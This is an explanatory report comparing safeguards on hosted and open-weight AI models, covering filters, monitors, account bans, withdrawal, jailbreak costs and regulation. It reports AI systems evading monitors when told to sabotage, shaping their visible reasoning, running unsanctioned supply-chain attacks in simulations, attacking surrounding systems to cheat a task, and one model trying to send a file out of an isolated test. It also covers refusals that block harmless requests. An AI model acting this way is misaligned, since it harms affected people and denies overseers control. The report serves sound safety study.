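Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a smaller, cheaper tool, released that August under Apache 2.0. Shieldstral has 3 billion weights, fits on a 16-gigabyte graphics processor and handles both text and images. A deployer asks it a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence, and gets a score rather than just a label. A mental-health service could block anything above a low score, while a security company could set the cutoff much higher.

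The low cost matters because every request must pass through the classifier. Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open classifiers up to seven times its size. The Decoder adds that on policies outside its training data, Shieldstral trails two models that reason before they answer. A deployer with unusual rules may therefore need a slower classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

Shieldstral gives developers who deploy Mistral's models a practical way to add the moderation that Mistral has told them to provide. They still have to choose the questions and cut-off scores themselves.

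## Safeguards that need a host

Someone who downloads gpt-oss can leave out the classifier OpenAI publishes to go with it, but a ChatGPT user can't switch off the filters on OpenAI's servers. A host has other controls, which depend on things only a host has, such as a record of past requests, an account it can close, or a version of the model it can replace for everyone.

### Filters on requests and answers

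A host needs the text of a conversation to filter it, and has to judge that text quickly because the user is waiting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage filter. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard identifies the kind of risk the answer poses and blocks the answer if the risk is too high.

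In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal activity with classifiers. If the activity suggests that Astra is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the text, and resumes if the check finds nothing wrong. This requires access to the machine that runs the model, and OpenAI has to train the classifiers separately for each model.

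Filters and refusals miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and reducing one kind of mistake often increases the other. SecureBio sorted biology requests into harmful and harmless ones, then tested Astra on them with the model's safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

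### Monitoring and account bans

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking steps. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who spread such steps across sessions, accounts and products. To detect these projects, a host has to keep past conversations and link them to a person. Anthropic, for example, requires customer data for its hosted model Claude Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that this lets the company study jailbreaks and reduce the harm from them.

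When an OpenAI account crosses a risk threshold, an automated system, and sometimes a person, examines it more closely. OpenAI can then monitor the account more heavily, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for a trusted-access programme, remove the most sensitive abilities, or ban the account.

OpenAI has a harder time acting against one person who uses its models through another company's product, because thousands of people may share that company's account. The company can attach an optional identifier to each end user's requests, which lets OpenAI restrict one user without cutting off the whole product.

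Developers ban users after at least some of the misuse has happened, and a banned person can try to open another account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool because its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

### Identity checks and trusted access

A host that knows who its users are can set different limits for them on the same model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public but offers Mythos only to selected American organisations that work on sensitive cybersecurity and biology research. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone could use the Mythos version.

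For this kind of access, the host needs proof of identity and usually some evidence of what the person or organisation does. Vetting can still fail if someone steals a trusted user's account or a trusted user goes beyond the work they described. OpenAI therefore requires individual members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for cyber defenders, to turn on extra account security.

A host may also lack the user information it needs to apply a rule. The US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

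### Repair and withdrawal

A host that learns of a weakness can fix it for all users at once. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session under certain conditions. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Other repairs take longer. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, an older model. Such a repair covers the reported weakness and perhaps similar ones, but not others that nobody has found yet.

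A developer can withdraw a hosted model without knowing anything about its users. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and his access ended at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours later. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the controls ended on 30 June and the model returned on 1 July.

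A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but doing so affects legitimate users as well as attackers. Anthropic objected that the government had forced it, over one narrow jailbreak, to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Withdrawal also cannot undo any help the model has already given an attacker.

### Google's six measures on a downloaded model

Google lists six examples of deployment measures for models that reach a dangerous capability level. These measures differ a good deal in what they can do once people have their own copies of a model.

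| Measure | What Google needs | Effect on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety post-training | The weights, before release | Works on every unmodified copy, until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Monitoring and analysis | Requests, answers and a history of use | None by Google on a private copy; a deployer can do its own |
| Account moderation | Accounts | None on a private copy |
| Jailbreak detection and patching | A copy to test and a way to replace the version in use | Google can find jailbreaks on its own copy, but users decide whether to install the fix |
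| User verification | Proof of identity | Google could check people before they download, but not those who get the file from someone else |
| Bug bounties | Outsiders willing to report flaws | Outsiders can find flaws as easily as on a hosted model, but the fix reaches only people who update |

Only safety post-training carries over to a downloaded copy. Google can still learn about the model's flaws from bug bounties and jailbreak detection, which help most if Google runs them before release or uses the results in the next version.

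User verification is the least clear case, because Google could ask for identification before a download. But Gemma 4's Apache licence would let anyone who passed the check post the file for everyone else. For the check to work, Google would need a stricter licence and recipients who kept the file secret, and Gemma would then no longer be an open-weight model.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

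OpenAI used most of these controls together when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, because Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI first tested Astra on known flaws. ExploitBench gives a model 41 past flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a full attack. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

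OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer V8 flaws. Astra took full control in 31.5% of attempts, while GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI rates High, did so in at most 5.5%. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test.

The evidence closest to OpenAI's definition came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on a version without some of the public release's protections. Adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an attack that gave an ordinary user full control.

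Irregular, an outside company that tests AI systems for cyber risks, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that attackers could use the model to cause meaningful harm, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI describes two such targets in its expert tests. Whether Astra meets the definition therefore depends partly on how secure a target must be to count as hardened. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which still allowed it to sell the model.

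### The safeguards around Astra and their measured strength

At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well as at release. It encrypted the saved copies of Astra and isolated them more strictly. It also monitored every internal run in which Astra used tools, and alerted staff who could stop the work. Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely. OpenAI delayed one large training run for future versions until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place.

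For the public release, OpenAI had to address the danger that malicious users would get Astra to attack hardened systems, and the danger that Astra would do something harmful that nobody had asked for.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI combined refusal training with the filters, account reviews and trusted access described above. It published several measures of how well these safeguards work.

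| Test | Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses cyber jailbreak prompts, without filters | 91.5% | 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Completes requests to write a proof-of-concept attack, with ordinary access | 2.4% | 92% with Daybreak Blue |
| Completes simulated attacks of the kind security teams run, with ordinary access | 7.4% | 76.9% with Daybreak Blue |

The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably smaller than it looks, because OpenAI designed the jailbreak prompts to beat its earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training.

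A refusal rate of 91.5% would still be weak protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and most attackers would have worse prompts than OpenAI's. But refusals don't stop people from trying again, whereas a host can notice repeated refusals and restrict the account.

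OpenAI also tested the model and its filters together. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no working attacks on ExploitBench. OpenAI's automated searches found some new jailbreaks, which the company then worked to block. Four private companies, which had more insight into the filters than ordinary users, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI set those criteria and reported the results itself.

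The Daybreak Blue figures show most directly how much the hosted controls block. Astra almost never writes a proof-of-concept attack for ordinary users, but the same model does so nine times out of ten for vetted defenders, who use such attacks to check whether a flaw is real. Even these defenders are far from having a helpful-only model. With their access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, though some of those were well outside the programme's purpose.

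The evidence on Astra's own behaviour is more mixed. In an OpenAI test based on the July break-in at Hugging Face, models faced a very hard task and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But on 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

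As a second layer, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions while it works, and can pause or end a task. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its reasoning shows. When researchers told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. When instructed to sabotage a task in other tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so it is a weak guide to how often Astra would do so in ordinary use. The monitor may still become less reliable as models improve.

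### If OpenAI had published Astra's weights

OpenAI did not publish Astra's weights. If it had, the protections it used during development would still have worked until the day of release. Every downloaded copy would have included the refusal training, and the 91.5% refusal rate would have applied to unmodified copies, because OpenAI measured it without filters. An attacker could then have removed the refusals by fine-tuning.

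Astra also has a stricter refusal setting, which OpenAI trained into the model and switches on for risky accounts. A downloaded copy would include this setting, but the person running the copy would decide whether to use it.

OpenAI could have published its filters as well, much as it did with gpt-oss-safeguard. A responsible company could install them alongside Astra, but an attacker would leave them out. A company that fine-tuned Astra might also have to retrain the filters that read the model's internal activity.

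The monitor for unauthorised actions would probably stay in use more often than the misuse filters. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files does not want the agent to delete or leak them, so it has its own reasons to run the monitor, and OpenAI would not have to force it to. The company would still need computing power to run the monitor and staff to respond to alerts.

If OpenAI had released the weights, it could not have banned accounts, withdrawn the model or controlled who got the advanced abilities. It could still have published fixes for new jailbreaks, but attackers would have had no reason to install them. With the refusals removed, an anonymous downloader would have had at least the access that Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders, and probably much more, since even Daybreak Blue blocks most of the advanced requests.

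### How much it costs to get past a hosted safeguard

Astra's results are close to the best that hosted safeguards can do, and some hosted models are much easier to misuse. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four hosted models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

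| Hosted model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every subject tested, $24 for cyber alone |

FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker who uses its automated tools with little effort, so an expert might do better. They also show that hosting a model adds little safety unless the company invests in its safeguards. Google can apply all six of its measures to Gemini, yet FAR.AI could break Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than the price of a cheap laptop. FAR.AI says known defences would have stopped every attack that worked.

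Government testers have found weaknesses even in the stronger systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier hosted OpenAI model, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours. The two articles may refer to the same work.

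The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the effort required to find them has grown quickly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold difference in expert time between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time rose from roughly ten minutes to seven hours. He also found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

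Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It aims instead to ensure that jailbreaks are either narrow or require a lot of resources, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that work. That is a reasonable aim for a host, which can act on what it catches. This approach also depends on testers getting access early enough. eWeek reports that Anthropic did not give the institute its latest model before release, so the institute's testers could not look for weaknesses beforehand.

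Even strong safeguards on Astra will prevent much less harm if open-weight models match its cybersecurity abilities, because attackers can then use those models instead.

### Stolen weights

Hosted safeguards protect a model only while the weights stay on the host's servers. A thief who copied Astra's weights would have the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model, and could pass the file on. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the weights, limits what data can leave its networks, and has a team that looks for insider threats.

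Companies do not try to stop every possible thief. Google recommends Security Level 2+ for models at its critical level for cyberattacks, although it recognises that well-resourced governments might want such a model. It reasons that automated defences could limit the damage from a theft, and that stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much. Since Security Level 2+ mainly addresses insiders and non-state groups, a capable intelligence service might well be able to steal the model. A stolen model would usually reach fewer people than a published one, but those people might be more dangerous.

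### The price of monitoring

Every check uses computing power that the host could otherwise sell. OpenAI runs its monitor for unauthorised actions on all of Astra's external work with tools, and says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. The monitor is also limited when a customer sends API requests without a lasting conversation record, because OpenAI can check each request but can't connect the requests or pause the conversation automatically.

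Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that false alarms from the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. A company that has left an agent running overnight through the API could lose hours of work.

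Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because a host can investigate a pattern of misuse only if it keeps some record of what people asked. OpenAI has agreed not to retain certain customers' data, and those agreements cover its monitor for unauthorised actions, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a task. Anthropic chose to keep the data for Fable 5 and admits that the policy has "real costs for us with customers", some of whom may prefer a model they can run themselves.

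## How far the business model explains the differences

OpenAI can ban someone from ChatGPT but not from gpt-oss, and Google has published far more about Gemini's dangerous capabilities than about Gemma's. Comparing two model lines from one developer is a better way to explain such differences than comparing OpenAI with Mistral, because a company's staff, knowledge and written policies are roughly the same for both lines. If OpenAI protects ChatGPT in a way that it doesn't protect gpt-oss, the reason may be the business model, meaning how the company offers a model and earns money from it. A lack of skill is not the reason, since the same company makes both.

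Comparing companies' open-weight and hosted models cannot isolate the effect of the business model. Each company chose which models to publish, and those models also differ from its hosted ones in ability, size, age and legal treatment.

### Rival explanations

A model's danger may lead a developer both to keep it on its own servers and to give it strong safeguards. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it kept a new model, Muse Spark, on its own servers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that early training "triggered some high risk areas", particularly in biology (telecomlive.in, *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*).

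Differences in ability matter less for OpenAI than one might expect. The hosted o4-mini is about as capable as gpt-oss-120b, and the two resist known jailbreaks about equally well, but o4-mini also has any safeguards OpenAI applies on its servers. A gap in ability would not explain why OpenAI tested gpt-oss so hard either, since a weaker model should need fewer tests. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release by fine-tuning it for harmful uses, and it does not appear to have published a similar test of any hosted model.

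For Google, the effect of the business model is hard to separate from the effect of the model's ability. Gemma is weaker than the main Gemini models, and under its framework Google promises full tests only for new frontier models. Google might therefore have published just as little about a hosted model of similar ability to Gemma. A fairer comparison would be between Gemma and one of Google's small hosted models.

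Mistral's largest model is open, so any difference in how it treats open and closed models can't be explained by the closed ones being larger. Mistral withheld the weights of Medium 3 and published those of Medium 3.5. It does not appear to have published safety results for either, so whether it releases a model's weights can't explain why the results are missing.

Differences in release date can also distort the comparison. OpenAI released Astra thirteen months after gpt-oss, and some of Astra's safeguards reflect what the company learned in between. ChatGPT Agent is a better match because OpenAI launched it less than three weeks before gpt-oss. OpenAI already relied on safeguards on its servers to sell ChatGPT Agent.

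EU law may explain part of the difference between Gemini and Gemma. Its paperwork exemptions for open-source models could lead a company to write less about a small open model, but they don't cover models that pose systemic risk, such as frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The main Gemini models probably fall into that category and Gemma 4 probably doesn't, so the law requires Google to test only the Gemini models for severe risks. This difference comes from the models' scale, not from how Google offers them, because a hosted model of Gemma's size would also be exempt from the tests. The law doesn't fully explain why Google published results for Gemini, though, since Google can keep its report to the AI Office confidential.

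Meta provides the best-matched pair. On 15 October 2026 it published Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks this is most likely the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on a general index of ability by one point. He quotes Meta's explanation in the model card that the training makes the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". If Lambert is right, the two versions are nearly the same in size, age and ability, and the open one has stronger built-in safeguards. This is only one pair, and Meta has not confirmed the match, but it suggests that how a company offers a model affects how the company trains it.

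### What a safeguard needs

People who say that a safeguard "doesn't work" for open models may mean that it is impossible without a host, that the developer would have to give something up to use it, or only that the developer hasn't implemented it.

Account bans, live monitoring and withdrawal for every user are impossible without a host, though the host does not have to be the developer.

Other safeguards work on downloadable models but reduce sales or trust. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material, which may make the model less useful to defenders. Mistral delayed the weights of Large 4 for three weeks. Google's licence for Gemma once banned harmful uses, but some companies fear losing the right to use a model under such terms. Safeguards on hosted models have similar drawbacks, since some customers dislike having their data stored and false alarms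 can interrupt their work.

Any developer could test what its model can do after harmful fine-tuning, ask outsiders to review the test, and publish the results. These steps take money and staff, and the results may be embarrassing, but none requires the developer to host the model for customers. Thinking Machines, a much smaller company than Google, published a limited version of such a test for its open model Inkling.

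Releasing a model's weights can even give a careful developer more to test. OpenAI intended gpt-oss-safeguard for sorting content, not for chatting with users. In *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI explains that it tested the models as chatbots anyway, because anyone who downloads them can use them that way. OpenAI could have blocked that use if it had hosted the classifier itself.

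Developers could also publish the scores that count as dangerous. OpenAI keeps its scores for High private, whereas Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives some numbers. Meta rates a model's hacking risk as moderate or lower if the model solves less than 75% of the simple challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. For models above moderate risk in chemistry and biology, Meta would accept, for example, safe responses to at least 80% of the requests in a biological weapons test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when testers use typical attacks. The second figure looks low, as it would let attackers succeed more than half the time, but outsiders can object to it because Meta has published it.

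### The three companies' practices

The table uses "unpublished" where a company does not appear to have released anything on the subject. The company may still have done the work privately.

| Practice | Needs a host? | OpenAI | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case test by fine-tuning | No | Published for gpt-oss | Unpublished for Gemma 4 | Unpublished for Large 4 |
| Outside review or testing | No | METR and others reviewed the gpt-oss test; outside groups also tested Astra | Outside groups, mostly unnamed, tested Gemini 3 Pro; unpublished for Gemma 4 | Security companies and state authorities tried Large 4; their findings are unpublished |
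| Thresholds for dangerous ability | No | Levels defined in words; scores for High unpublished | Levels defined in words | Unpublished |
| Results on biological weapons | No | Published for gpt-oss and hosted models | Published for Gemini 3 Pro; unpublished for Gemma 4 | Unpublished for Large 4 |
| Filtering of training data | No | Removed weapons-related text for gpt-oss; effect unpublished | Filtered Gemma 4's data; details unpublished | Unpublished |
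| Monitoring of use | Yes | On its own servers; not on private copies of gpt-oss | Among its measures for hosted models; promised for Gemma, but method unpublished | Automated moderation on its own servers; not on private copies |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Possible for hosted models; impossible for gpt-oss copies | Removed Gemma from AI Studio; downloaded copies still work | Retires models from its own service; downloaded copies still work |

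The three companies are much alike in the safety practices that require them to host the model. The main difference there is between each company's hosted and downloadable models, as we would expect if the business model were the cause. The companies differ a good deal from one another in practices that don't require hosting. For example, OpenAI has published a worst-case test of an open model, while Google and Mistral, which also release open models, have not. The business model doesn't explain that difference well. Company habits, resources and the expected danger of each model probably matter more.

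Hosting can still help with the practices that don't require it. Stanford CRFM quotes Mistral's terms of service, which allow the company to train on customers' data that its automated moderation has flagged. Mistral can therefore collect real examples of misuse and use them to improve its next model, open or closed. It gets no such examples from people who run its models privately.

### When hosting and control come apart

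Some commercial arrangements give a hosted model some of the risks of an open one, or an open model some of the controls of a hosted one. These cases help show which part of the business model matters to the differences in safety rules.

When a developer lets customers fine-tune a closed model, it trains a private copy on the customer's examples and keeps the weights on its own servers. Meta treats this arrangement like an open-weight release when deciding how to test a model. For ordinary hosted access, it considers attackers who can only send prompts. If it offers fine-tuning or publishes the weights, it also considers attackers who can retrain the model, and estimates the worst case by training the model on dangerous subjects itself. The need for a test like OpenAI's therefore depends on whether outsiders can alter the model, which fine-tuning allows even when the weights are secret.

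The host of a fine-tuned model can still inspect the customer's training examples, test the new copy, and filter the copy's output. Inspecting the examples is not enough by itself, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals.

Customers can also negotiate contracts under which the developer keeps none of their data. Filters still work then, but the developer has no history to search for a harmful project spread over many requests. OpenAI has agreed to such terms with certain customers, while Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for Claude Fable 5. Both companies sell hosted access, so hosting makes this kind of monitoring possible but does not guarantee it.

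Some customers run a closed model on their own machines, as Mistral allows under its confidentiality terms. A customer's employee with access to the weights could fine-tune away the refusals without Mistral noticing, but Mistral can require audits or updates in the contract. Such a contract gives Mistral less control than monitoring on its own servers. It still gives much more control than publishing the weights, because few people have the file and each customer has something to lose.

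Open models often run on other companies' servers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven companies that served the model from its first day, including Groq and Together AI. Any of them could filter requests and close accounts. Meta's model card recommends extra guardrails but leaves deployers to add them.

The licence could give Meta more influence over these hosts. Lambert explains that companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model, and that other developers use similar clauses to get a share of hosting revenue. Meta could also use this agreement to require large hosts to monitor requests, keep records for a time and cut off abusive customers. Mistral could do the same, since anyone selling hosting of Large 4 needs its permission.

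Such agreements would not stop a capable attacker, who could rent bare servers and load the weights without telling Meta or Mistral. But they might stop many others, because most people will find it easier to pay a host than to run a large model themselves. Muse Spark Open, for example, can run on two desktop computers, but each needs 512 gigabytes of memory. A developer that gives up its own controls can therefore still arrange for hosts to apply some, as long as its licence leaves it with bargaining power. OpenAI and Google gave up most of that power when they chose the Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss and Gemma 4.

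### Alibaba's change of course

Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, has gone back and forth on whether to publish the weights of its strongest models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes a shift in early 2026 towards keeping the strongest models closed and publishing weaker ones. In August, Alibaba published the weights of a Max model for the first time, Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max only through its own services, though it plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

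Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max each have 2.4 trillion weights, so size doesn't explain the change from open to closed weights. Alibaba's announcement doesn't mention publishing the new model's weights or give a reason for withholding them. Revenue is an obvious possibility, because nobody else can sell access to a model that only Alibaba has. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) lists Alibaba's price as $1.50 per million tokens sent and $4.50 per million returned.

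The business model doesn't neatly explain Alibaba's safety measures. Stan reports that the company removed training data meant to improve attack skills, kept data for defensive work such as fixing software flaws, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These measures would also have worked in a downloadable model, where the developer has little else to rely on, yet Alibaba announced them for a model on its own servers. Stan presents them as changes, which suggests that the open Qwen3.8-Max lacked at least some of them.

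Timing and outside pressure may be better explanations. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from an open model a few weeks earlier, so the practice may have been spreading among Chinese developers. Stan also connects the changes to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. In October the AI company Cohere reported that one of them, the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment.

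### Meta's move from open to closed and partly back

The business explanation should apply easily to Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying in 2024 that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue", unlike at companies that sell access to their models. If revenue alone determined whether Meta released its models openly, the company would have had little reason to stop.

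In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Nine months later, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, which worried developers who had built products on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*.

Meta's test reports give some support to Wang's explanation that Muse Spark was too risky to publish. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version of the model that reasons for longer, states that tests without safeguards could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology. The same was true of the original Muse Spark. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" when people used the model through its chat service. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about ChatGPT Agent.

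But Meta's commercial position had also changed. It had spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI, Wang's previous company, and it now offers developers paid access to its models. Selling access gives a company a new reason to keep weights private, and safety is a more attractive reason to give in public. The available evidence can't show whether safety or commercial interest mattered more.

Meta then returned to publishing some models. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. In October it launched its strongest model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed, and a few days later it published Muse Spark Open. Like Google, Meta now keeps its best model on its own servers and publishes weaker ones, but Muse Spark Open has about 26 times as many weights as the largest Gemma.

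It is unclear how Muse Spark Open passed Meta's safety review. Meta's framework requires safeguards on a high-risk open model to withstand attackers who can retrain it, and no published method reliably keeps a model refusing after such retraining. The newer model may have tested as less dangerous before safeguards than the April one, or Meta may have changed its criteria, since it assessed the open release under a framework with a new name. When it published the weights, Meta reported that the model met the required thresholds and promised a full evaluation report. Meta's earlier framework commits it to updating a model's risk report when the model moves from closed to open access, a practice any developer with both kinds of model could copy.

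### The dispute over rules for open models

Governments that regulate AI have to decide how much to rely on controls that only a model's host can apply. Defenders of open models argue that rules built around hosting favour closed firms. OpenAI's framework is an example of how this could happen. It gives three ways to show that a model rated High is safe enough to release, and two of them are unavailable if the weights are public. OpenAI's criteria are voluntary, but a government that made them law would come close to banning open models at that level, and companies that sell access would lose some of their cheapest competitors.

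Such rules could also benefit hosted models with very weak safeguards. A law that treated servers and user accounts as sufficient protection would favour Grok 4.5, a hosted model that FAR.AI found very cheap to jailbreak, over an open model that had passed a demanding worst-case test.

Openness also has safety benefits that a list of host-side controls leaves out. Outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission. Hossain and colleagues, for example, could run their tampering attacks only because they had the weights. Defenders can also keep using an open model when a hosted one refuses their requests or a government order shuts it down.

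Zuckerberg adds an argument about power in *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. In an interview described in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he criticised labs for training stronger models and "then not even releasing them". His argument supports wide access more clearly than it supports public weights. Meta keeps Muse Wonder on its own servers, and people who use it there depend on Meta.

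The opposing argument is that a developer has all of a host's controls until it publishes the weights, and no regulator forces it to give them up. It can foresee that it won't be able to ban a criminal or repair a flaw afterwards, and the people whom misuse would harm have no part in the decision. On this view, a lower standard for open models would let a developer escape a duty by making itself unable to perform it. The developer could instead host the model, filter its training data more strictly, or publish a weaker model.

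Some critics reject both business models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, who asked why Meta thinks "they — or anyone — could control" something far smarter than people. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development that would also cover hosted models.

The dispute extends to distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reports that the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distill American models, and that Zuckerberg wants the authorities to reconsider. A crackdown would protect firms that sell access to strong models. It could also make open models less dangerous, since distillation can pass on dangerous abilities.

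Part of the disagreement would disappear if rules specified a result and left the method to the developer. Drawing on Meta's way of choosing tests, a regulator could ask every developer to show what a competent attacker could do with the access the developer plans to give. A hosted model with weak filters would do badly, and a closed model that customers can fine-tune would face the same retraining attacks as an open one. The rule would not require account bans, which open-weight developers cannot carry out, so they could not fairly object on that ground.

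Once a model became dangerous enough, such a rule would still be harder to satisfy with public weights, because attackers can remove the model's refusals. Defenders of openness would want the regulator to weigh the benefits of publication against that risk, as Google's framework does for security. Critics could reply that the benefits are hard to measure and that the company estimating them also wants to publish.
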